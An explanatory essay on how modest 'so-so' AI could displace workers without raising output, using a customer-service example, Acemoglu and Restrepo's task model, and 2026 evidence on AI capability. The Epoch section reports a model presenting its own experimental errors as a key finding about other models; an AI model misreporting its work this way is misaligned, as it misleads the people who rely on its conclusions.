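# Persistent mid-quality AI: how modest technology could still displace many workers

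## What is the mid-quality AI scenario?

In the mid-quality AI scenario, artificial intelligence becomes good enough that firms replace some workers with it, but not cheap or good enough to make society much richer. AI keeps improving step by step, but it brings no transformative gains, meaning gains in medicine, energy, science or output large enough to change living standards broadly within a few years.

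The economist best known for this worry is Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who won the Nobel memorial prize in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), Acemoglu most fears "so-so automation", which lets companies cut jobs without a real productivity boost. He is less afraid of AI that takes over everyone's job, since AI that powerful would at least raise productivity enormously.

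### A customer-service department

A hypothetical company has 100 customer-service agents who each earn $40,000 a year and together answer a million enquiries. Their job consists of tasks such as resetting passwords, explaining bills, calming angry callers, and noticing that forty people have complained about the same faulty part. A system that handles only passwords and bills can't do any agent's whole job, but it can still reduce the number of jobs because the company can combine the remaining tasks into fewer posts.

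The department costs $5 million a year. The wage bill (employment times the average wage) is $4 million, and phones, software and office space cost the other $1 million. The company buys an AI system for $1.5 million a year that answers 400,000 of the enquiries, and it dismisses 40 agents. The wage bill falls to $2.4 million and total costs fall to $4.9 million, so the company saves $100,000 a year.

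Enquiries answered per worker have risen by two-thirds, from 10,000 to nearly 16,700, but this figure divides the machine's answers among the remaining staff and leaves out the machine's cost. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, includes that cost. The department produces the same million answers for 2% less money, so its TFP has risen by about 2% if the answers are as good as before. If the system leaves 20,000 customers without a usable answer, the department solves 980,000 problems for $4.9 million, which is the old rate of 200,000 per million dollars. The TFP gain is then zero, but the company still saves $100,000 as long as those customers stay.

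The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers. Of the $5 million that used to flow through the department, its workers received 80%. They now receive 48%, and almost all of the lost pay has gone to the supplier of the AI system. (The supplier employs people too, so the fall across the whole economy would be smaller.)

The 40 agents are displaced, but not necessarily unemployed. An unemployed person has no job and is looking for one, whereas a displaced worker may find another job within weeks, perhaps at lower pay, or may stop looking and no longer count as unemployed. *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job they had held for at least three years because the employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their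 position or shift. Nearly two-thirds of those displaced in 2023–2025 were back in work by January 2026, while 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force. These figures cover displacement from every cause, not just AI, but they show why a technology could displace many people and hardly change the unemployment rate.

The company could instead have laid off none of its 100 agents and stopped replacing those who quit. In a few years it would have the same 60 posts, but the official count of displaced workers would be zero.

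### Three claims that can fail separately

None of the three claims follows from the other two, so each has to be checked against different evidence: test scores for the first, output and total factor productivity for the second, and staffing decisions for the third.

Even if AI leaps ahead instead of improving gradually, the gains may not be transformative, because something other than AI may be holding output back. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, for example, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In that study, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code, but only 30% more software releases.

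The second claim can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the price of the customer-service system fell a little every year, from $1.5 million to $100,000. The improvement would be gradual and the 40 jobs would still be gone, but the department would now cost $3.5 million, 30% less than at the start. Savings like that across much of the economy would be transformative. The second claim therefore depends heavily on what AI costs and how fast the cost falls. It also depends on the period considered, because a technology that changes little in five years can change a great deal in forty.

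As for the third claim, the company might have kept its agents and used the system to help them answer better. In a 2024 Time interview, Acemoglu cited work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson showing that AI can slightly improve customer service in this way. Acemoglu expected most companies to use it to eliminate the agents instead. Measuring what AI can do would not settle that prediction, because it is about what managers will choose.

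### Who has described such a future

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts opinion on AI and work into three loose camps. The alarmed believe AI will substitute for a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The patient expect it to displace and complement workers gradually, over several decades or longer. The excited think it will create more opportunities for human labour than it eliminates. Tawil attributes these differences to disagreement over how fast AI improves and how much the barriers to adoption matter, and over how strongly and quickly AI creates new jobs.

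The mid-quality scenario does not fit neatly into any of these camps. The alarmed camp argues from three premises: AI will soon be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will prefer it and lay people off, and too few new jobs will appear. A believer in the mid-quality scenario rejects the first premise but accepts the other two, and agrees with the patient camp that AI will add little to output for years. Tawil's example shows that the two remaining premises can hold with very little technology. When four checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers, output per worker rises and employment falls. Tawil also allows that the camps could each be partly right, or right one after another.

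Acemoglu's version is the closest match. He and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Boston University, use the term "so-so technologies" for advances that displace workers without much improving productivity or the quality of service. MIT Sloan gives self-checkout and automated phone lines as the standard examples. In the Time interview, Acemoglu described how offices might adopt such technologies. Consultants, journalists and technology leaders tell executives that they are falling behind, so the executives invest in AI, and automation is the easiest use for it. The result "will more or less work". A firm that replaces its accountants with an improved tax program does not go bankrupt, but some work gets stuck and senior managers have to sort it out.

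Acemoglu's forecasts support the second claim better than the third. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (June 2026), Lichtenberg reported an estimate that AI will add roughly 0.55% to TFP over the next decade, with only about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term. That gain is small, but automating 5% of tasks is not mass displacement either. In 2024 Acemoglu expected no occupation to vanish by 2030 and no massive effect on the number of jobs within about five years. He was more concerned about the quality of jobs if displaced workers all end up in fast food. The claim that mid-quality AI will displace a large part of the workforce therefore needs evidence beyond these forecasts.

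One story that circulated online goes much further. In it, a corporation buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of the architects and lets customers design buildings by talking to a chatbot. The buildings are mouldy, hot and badly laid out, but so cheap that the developer makes a bigger profit than with human architects. Other industries copy the method, expertise declines, and the story ends when an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The writer considers all this very unlikely and uses it to illustrate present-day worries. The first episode is the most instructive for an economist, because the person who chooses the cheap system doesn't have to live in the buildings.

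Narayanan and Kapoor accept slow economic change but doubt that it brings mass layoffs. They call AI a "normal technology", a category that includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that the two reviewed in draft, lays out their reasoning. After an invention, someone builds a product on it, people and firms adopt the product, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. Progress at the early stages depends on lessons from the later ones, so the process takes decades. In the meantime, more and more human work consists of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that for labour "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

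In their 2026 essay on programmers, Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that a person is accountable for. AI has sped up execution, but execution was never the bottleneck. Studies from before the AI boom put coding at between 9% and 61% of developers' time. Deciding and delivering are hard to automate for reasons that better models alone will not remove, so Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold of ability. They argue that when AI does reduce the need for staff, firms mostly slow hiring and rarely fire people.

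Narayanan and Kapoor think the pattern holds for most knowledge work, but it is less obvious for customer service. Agents there make few decisions, and while cheaper software leads people to want more software, cheaper answers about phone bills will hardly lead them to ask ten times as many questions. Tawil notes that even many people who expect slow change think customer-service jobs will decline significantly within fifteen years. So AI could be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still produce the mid-quality scenario in particular occupations.

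In May 2026, Molly Kinder, who has published research on AI and work with the Brookings Institution and the Yale Budget Lab, described a "messy middle", the years or possibly decades between today's mostly intact job market and a world in which machines can do essentially everything. She expects job losses to be concentrated among well-paid office workers, while airport workers who clean terminals, load bags and deal with stranded passengers largely keep their jobs. A law firm might have as many partners as now, much higher profits per partner, and a fraction of the junior staff.

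Kinder's "messy middle" resembles the mid-quality scenario in who gets hurt, but it assumes more capable AI, since higher profits per partner mean that AI has saved the firm a lot of money. Kinder compares it to American deindustrialisation, in which factory workers lost their livelihoods while living standards rose nationally. In the mid-quality scenario, living standards would rise very little or not at all. Kinder calls the messy middle a claim "grounded in mechanism, not yet a measurement".

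### Two richer futures

In February 2026, the investment-research firm CitriniResearch made a different scenario famous with *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, an essay written as a memo from June 2028 and labelled "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, AI agents do the work of office staff at a tiny fraction of the cost, and output per hour grows at rates not seen since the 1950s. The laid-off workers spend less, firms that sell to them weaken and buy more AI to protect their margins, and more layoffs follow. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Output does not boom throughout the scenario, because the lack of spending tips the economy into recession by the second quarter of 2027.

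Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reported that the social media post launching the essay drew 19 million views in a day. It also questioned two of the essay's assumptions, that companies could shed staff so quickly and that Washington would not respond aggressively. CitriniResearch's crisis differs from the mid-quality scenario because it starts from extremely good AI. In one of its examples, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, so it keeps half of the $30 million it saves in wages. The customer-service department kept $100,000 out of $1.6 million, about 6%.

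The other future is abundance, which has two versions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Tawil counts among those excited about AI, writes that it may bring the greatest economic boom of all time, with record growth in jobs and wages. In the second version, which Kinder describes as Silicon Valley's promise, AI and robots do nearly all the work, and the main economic question is how to share an enormous surplus.

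| Future | Gains in output | Job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-quality AI, close to Acemoglu's so-so automation | Small | Substantial, with the number in dispute |
| AI as normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Large, but over decades | Few layoffs; slower hiring |
| Messy middle (Kinder) | Large for some firms and their owners, short of abundance | Heavy among well-paid office workers |
| Abundant intelligence (CitriniResearch) | A boom, then a recession | 10.2% unemployment by mid-2028 |
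| Abundance | Enormous | None on balance, or nearly all work becomes optional |

The size of the gains limits how much anyone could compensate the people who lose their jobs. If a government taxed away the whole $100,000 that the customer-service company saved and gave it to the 40 former agents, each would get $2,500 a year in place of a $40,000 salary. The same tax on the company in CitriniResearch's example would replace half of the lost pay. In the customer-service case, the $100,000 is the whole gain only if the AI supplier spends the full $1.5 million it receives on chips, electricity and engineers' time. If running the system costs the supplier far less, the technology has produced a large gain, which goes to the supplier as profit.

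## Does AI at the end of 2026 still fit the scenario?

In the scenario, AI improves gradually and brings no breakthroughs large enough to change living standards broadly. A stronger claim, that AI makes no scientific breakthroughs at all, no longer holds in mathematics.

### The proofs of 2026

In January 2026 the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt put current models at about "the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Quanta Magazine (2026) dates the first historically significant AI proof to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In July Levant Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old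 question about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the ten, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that earlier AI results had not had the same personal effect. In the post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most excited by a new lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications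 needed to compute the permanent, a function of a matrix.

Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) covers a later milestone, OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. On 26 October it released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but its report, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), criticized how the earlier human work behind it was credited.

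It took AI less than a year to get from contest problems to these. In mathematics, then, "gradual" fails along with "no breakthroughs".

The economic claim is harder to refute, because a theorem can be very deep without raising economic output. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, so a fast method almost certainly doesn't exist. Knowing this lets engineers stop looking for a better approximation, but it doesn't improve the one they already use. The Yang–Mills proof gives a rigorous basis to a theory that physicists had been using successfully for decades. Some of this mathematics may prove very valuable, but probably not within the few years that the definition of transformative gains allows.

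### How fast AI is improving elsewhere

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year.

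The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid an earlier METR analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

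AI progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The interval around that estimate is wide, about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

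Whether all this counts as gradual depends partly on how "gradual" is defined, since a quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes no sudden leaps. But AI will stay mid-quality for decades only if the growth slows a lot or matters much less outside software than inside it.

There is decent evidence for the second possibility. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the clearest signs of acceleration in programming and mathematics. In both fields, a computer can check answers, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones millions of times. No such check exists for a sales strategy or a difficult conversation with a client. METR's November tests included some work of that kind. In one test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's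 staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

Even within AI companies, agents' performance varies a good deal by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's internal figures, which show agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

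### The MIT study of ordinary tasks

Most people who might lose work to AI don't write inference code. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group, is the broadest test of ordinary office work. It first reported results in April, and a July revision roughly doubled the number of tasks. The figures here come from the revision.

The study took its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. A language model identified 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones where AI could save at least 10% of a worker's time. Another model wrote realistic examples of these tasks, with all the necessary information in the prompt. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the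 occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 ("minimally sufficient") meant that the answer met the minimum requirements and a manager could use it without changes. An 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better.

Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Only about 10% were sufficient but worse than an average worker's, while 40% needed editing or complete rework. "Mid-quality" therefore describes the average fairly but not most answers, which either needed a person to fix them or were at least as good as an average worker's. A firm that replaces staff with such a system still needs someone to tell the good work from the failures.

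Mertens and colleagues also asked whether AI progress comes as a crashing wave, in which models go from nearly always failing a kind of task to nearly always succeeding within a short time, or as a rising tide that lifts success on all tasks together. Their test is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With all the models pooled, they estimate

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person).

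The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula gives about 68% success on a ten-minute task and 57% on a ten-hour one. For the software and research tasks in an early METR study, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep. With that slope, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on one task would succeed only about 34% of the time on a task ten times as long. When success falls off so steeply, each improvement suddenly makes a new band of tasks feasible. On ordinary office tasks, improvement was spread more evenly. The best models went from 60% to just over 70% success on 90-minute tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and improved by similar amounts on shorter and longer ones.

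This is the best evidence that AI is improving gradually, but the improvement is still fast. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, by 2030 the best models will do most of the tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time, and will beat the average worker 78% to 91% of the time. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since computing power, hardware and algorithms may all improve more slowly than they have. But the newest model in their study is from August 2025, and METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress sped up after that.

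The same data yield a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that a model can do at a given success rate, which looks even faster than METR's figure. But when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success greatly increases the feasible length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. The feasible length also depends heavily on the success rate required. At 80% success, it never exceeded about five minutes during the period they studied.

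Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar number from other evidence. Naam estimated that METR's chart would imply that the best models of September 2026 could do tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from internal data, which was about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which was about 9. The comparison is rough, partly because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from general benchmark scores. Naam also acknowledges the objections that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead. Still, both sets of evidence indicate that the tasks AI can do unsupervised and reliably in real work are much shorter than the headline horizons.

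The MIT study probably overstates what AI can do in another way, because its models received everything they needed in the prompt. An employee has to find the right file, ask a colleague and notice that the figures are last year's. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates don't mean the same share of tasks "can or should be automated today".

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

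Epoch AI tested some of what the MIT study left out. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools. Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that it could hand the task over to the model.

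Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65%, and that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. One failure shows how partial success can do harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusions.

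*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which again none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. If the rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month. Epoch is a small research organisation with demanding standards, and its tasks are more like a think tank's than a call centre's. A company that wants passable answers about phone bills would accept lower-quality work.

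Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the economic impact to grow as more tasks reach this point. Smooth progress in ability can therefore change work abruptly. A model that improves from 65% to 90% may save the reviewer some time, but the last few points can make the reviewer unnecessary.

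Even then, plenty of work would remain. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence. Mollick defines that as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that the definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### Medicine and energy

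Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is the best-known drug for which AI both picked the biological target and designed the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports its phase 2 trial, the second of three phases of human testing and the first serious test of whether a drug works. The trial followed 71 patients for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. That is promising, but the trial was far too small and short to show that the drug prolongs life.

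Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along. In December 2025, Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in phase 3 trials, the last stage before an application for approval. Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule with software that combines machine learning and physics simulations, so AI's share of the credit is debatable. At the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug designed by AI. The first approval would add only one treatment for one disease. To raise living standards broadly, AI would have to make many more drugs succeed or shorten the trials, which take years because researchers must wait to see what happens to patients.

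AI's clearest effect on energy so far is to raise demand. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use more than twice as much by 2030. AI contributes to supply mainly through materials research, which might one day lead to better batteries or solar cells. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a model had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them likely to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Even a useful material must pass years of testing, and then a factory must be built to produce it. The claim that AI brings no transformative gains therefore still holds in medicine and energy.

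### Why more ability may not mean more output

The same obstacle shows up in software, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). The gap between coding and releases is about the size expected if coding takes a third of the time needed for a release, and deciding, reviewing, testing and selling take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes 12% of the old total time instead of 33%. The whole project then takes 79% as long as before, so the team can release 27% more. If coding took no time at all, the team could release only 50% more.

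Scientists describe something similar. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI makes it easy to come up with ideas, but experiments with mice and microscopes take as long as before. Similarly, in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but said overall progress would probably not keep up with those measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

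Bottlenecks aren't permanent, because firms can reorganise the slow stages and AI may learn to do some of them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if it succeeds, deciding which experiments to run might get faster too. In 2026, AI changed much faster than the organisations that use it, so evidence from that year is a better guide to the next few years than to the next twenty.

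### A brilliant machine in the customer-service department

The scenario's description of the technology no longer fits well. AI that proves famous conjectures isn't mediocre, and time horizons are growing tenfold a year, so only the evidence from ordinary office work still supports the word "gradual". But mid-quality AI is defined by its effects on jobs and output, so a very capable system can still fit the definition.

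In the customer-service department from the first section, the 20,000 customers left without a usable answer cancelled out the productivity gain. Suppose the company replaces its AI with a model that costs the same but can also prove theorems. All 20,000 customers now get their answer, and productivity is 2% higher than before the company bought any AI. The 40 agents are gone in both cases. The model's remaining abilities add nothing, because customers don't have harder questions about their phone bills. This is why a low forecast such as Acemoglu's doesn't depend on AI being weak.

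A much lower price would refute the economic claim in this department, and so would a model that does something there that nobody could do before, such as finding the faulty part behind the complaints and getting it fixed. The evidence on price is mixed. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 to solve a problem on which mathematicians had been stuck for a decade, yet some of its top researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, as Udinmwen reports. That can be a bargain when the result is a better AI model, but no call centre would pay it.

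## How can a machine barely better than a worker reduce the demand for labour?

A company gains from a machine that does the work even slightly more cheaply than people, but workers as a whole don't, at least at first, because they lose the work and need a large gain elsewhere in the economy to make up for it. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a model that helps calculate how large that gain has to be.

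### Tasks on a line

In the model, production is a line of tasks, ordered by how good people are at them compared with machines. In the customer-service department, resetting passwords would come near the start and calming angry callers near the end. Machines can do every task up to a threshold, I, and firms use them for those tasks because they cost less than workers. People do the rest, up to the last task, N.

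Automation moves I forward. When new tasks appear that people do better than machines, N moves forward and the oldest tasks, at the start of the line, become obsolete, so the line stays at length 1. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives radiology as an example of new tasks, since the occupation exists only because of radiography. Delivery jobs that depend on smartphones and satellite positioning are another example.

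Within a single task, machines and people are interchangeable. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this assumption with the example of a welding robot, which is for practical purposes a perfect substitute for a person welding car parts. Across the whole economy, machines and people are much less interchangeable because they specialise in different tasks.

The model measures the demand for labour by the wage bill, which equals value added times the labour share. Value added is the worth of what an economy produces, minus the worth of the materials it uses up. The wage bill can therefore change only if value added changes or workers get a different share of it.

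Labour's share of income depends on how spending responds when a task gets cheaper. The simplest assumption is that buyers spend a constant share of their money on each task, whatever its price, which economists call an elasticity of substitution of 1. The labour share is then N − I, the fraction of tasks that people still do. If people do 60% of the tasks, they receive 60% of income.

### The size of the two effects

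Suppose that I moves forward by a small amount, ΔI. The income from the newly automated tasks now goes to the owners of machines, so the labour share falls. This is the displacement effect. But the tasks also cost less, so the same people and machines can produce more in total, which is the productivity effect. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, describe how this gain can reach other workers. Lower costs lead to lower prices, so customers can buy what they bought before and spend the money left over on other things, which somebody has to produce.

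With an elasticity of 1 and fixed amounts of labour and capital, the two effects are

productivity effect = ΔI × ln(1 / (1 − s))

displacement effect = ln((N − I − ΔI) / (N − I)).

Here s is the fraction by which the machine cuts the cost of a task, at the wages and machine prices when the task switches from workers to the machine. The change in the wage bill is the sum of the two effects.

When the saving s is small, ln(1 / (1 − s)) is almost equal to s, so the productivity effect is roughly the amount of work that switches to machines times the saving on it. A machine that saves 1% therefore adds hardly anything to output. The displacement effect doesn't depend on s, so workers lose the same tasks and the same share of income whether the machine is 1% or 90% cheaper.

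Suppose workers receive 60% of an economy's income, and machines then take over 3% of all tasks from them, reducing the labour share to 57%.

| Saving on the automated tasks | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Change in the wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.3% | −5.1% | −4.8% |
| 50% | +2.1% | −5.1% | −3.0% |
| 82% | +5.1% | −5.1% | 0 |
| 90% | +6.9% | −5.1% | +1.8% |

(These percentages are logarithmic, so that they add up. In ordinary percentages, a fall from 60 to 57 is 5.0%.)

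Workers as a whole break even only when the saving reaches about 82%, meaning the machine costs less than a fifth of the wages it replaces. The AI system in the customer-service department replaced $1.6 million of wages for $1.5 million, a saving of 6%. Even the company in CitriniResearch's scenario, which kept half of what it saved in wages, would fall well short of 82%. But if the price of the customer-service system dropped to $100,000, the saving would be 94%, and the wage bill of an economy that automated on those terms would rise by about 3%.

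The wage bill could fall through lower pay, fewer jobs or both, and the arithmetic doesn't show which. The calculation here assumes a fixed amount of labour, so everybody keeps working and wages fall by almost 5%. In Restrepo's version, people work less when pay falls, so employment drops too. If employers can't or won't cut pay, most of the loss comes from lost jobs.

The break-even figure also depends on the elasticity of substitution. If that elasticity is below 1, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on a task when it becomes cheaper, so less income goes to the machines. Restrepo shows that this limits the fall in the labour share of the firms and industries that automate, but never reverses it.

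### What makes a technology so-so

In this model, so-so technology means automation for which s is small. Acemoglu and colleagues note that s can be small when the machine is just productive enough to outcompete people, or when people were already fairly good at the tasks. So even a very capable system can be so-so if the people it replaces did the work well and cheaply.

When a firm replaces a machine with one that does the same task better, it displaces no workers, and in the model wages rise. The customer-service company would be doing this if it later bought a better AI system to answer the same 400,000 enquiries. A first generation of so-so AI could therefore reduce the demand for labour, and later generations could make up for it by doing the same tasks more cheaply. The new systems would help less if they also took over more tasks, which is likely if AI keeps improving.

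Tools that make workers more productive do not reliably benefit them. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which helps workers only with drilling. If customers don't want many more holes, the firm needs fewer hours of drilling, and pay can fall. In their model, only new tasks reliably raise both wages and the labour share. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that AI will "augment" workers, which could mean either giving them a better tool for an existing task or creating a new occupation.

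It is also hard to tell from one company's payroll which effect is larger. A firm that automates can cut its prices, win customers from its rivals and end up with more staff while the rivals shrink. Restrepo points out that many studies find faster employment growth at firms that automate than at their competitors, but that this is weak evidence about employment in the economy as a whole.

### The American wage bill, 1947–2017

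Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to explain the growth of the US wage bill after the Second World War. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the wage bill could grow roughly in step with output. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks raised demand by less. The net effect was to reduce the demand for labour by 0.35% a year, or about a tenth of the wage bill over thirty years.

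Productivity growth slowed in the same period. If machines had taken over more tasks at a large saving, it should have sped up, other things being equal. More displacement alongside slower productivity growth is what one would expect from so-so technology, though productivity growth may have slowed for reasons unrelated to automation.

Nobody counts the tasks that machines take over each year, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the figures from the labour share in each industry. They first removed the part of the change in the national wage bill that came from output growth and from shifts between industries with high and low labour shares. They then removed the change expected from the cost of labour relative to capital, given an assumed elasticity of substitution. They attributed the remainder to changes in tasks, counting a fall over five years as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

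One problem with this method is that automation isn't the only thing that can lower an industry's labour share. Companies may raise their prices further above their costs, unions may weaken, or large firms that pay out little of their income in wages may gain market share. Offshoring is especially hard to separate from automation because, in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, it makes no difference to American workers whether a robot in the United States or a worker in Vietnam assembles a smartphone.

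The method also records only the net change when an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, so both displacement and reinstatement may have been larger than the published figures. The near tie before 1987 could have resulted from much bigger movements in both directions.

More direct evidence suggests that automation explains a good part of the remainder, but not all of it. Restrepo's review describes a study of the use of industrial robots, other dedicated machinery and specialised software in 49 US industries between 1987 and 2016. These technologies accounted for about half of the decline in the labour share across industries. The correlation held after controlling for mark-ups, sales concentration and falling union membership, but it does not prove that automation caused the decline.

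### The long-run objection

The example with the 82% threshold kept the amount of capital fixed, and much of the result depends on that assumption. After a 10% saving, the wage bill is down by 4.8%, but the share of income going to owners of capital rises from 40% to 43%, so they earn nearly 8% more from the same machines. These higher returns should attract investment. As firms add machines, each worker has more capital to work with, and wages start to recover.

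Caselli and Manning ask where wages end up once this process is complete. In the simplest version of their argument, there is one good and one kind of worker, doubling all inputs doubles output, and competition leaves no pure profit. Leaving out materials, workers then receive everything that doesn't go to capital:

total wages = output − (r + δ) × K,

where K is the capital stock, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. A better technology produces more output from the same labour and capital. Firms also add capital, but only until the last machine produces just enough to cover its own cost, so the extra capital takes nothing from wages. If the interest rate stays the same, the whole gain from the technology goes to workers.

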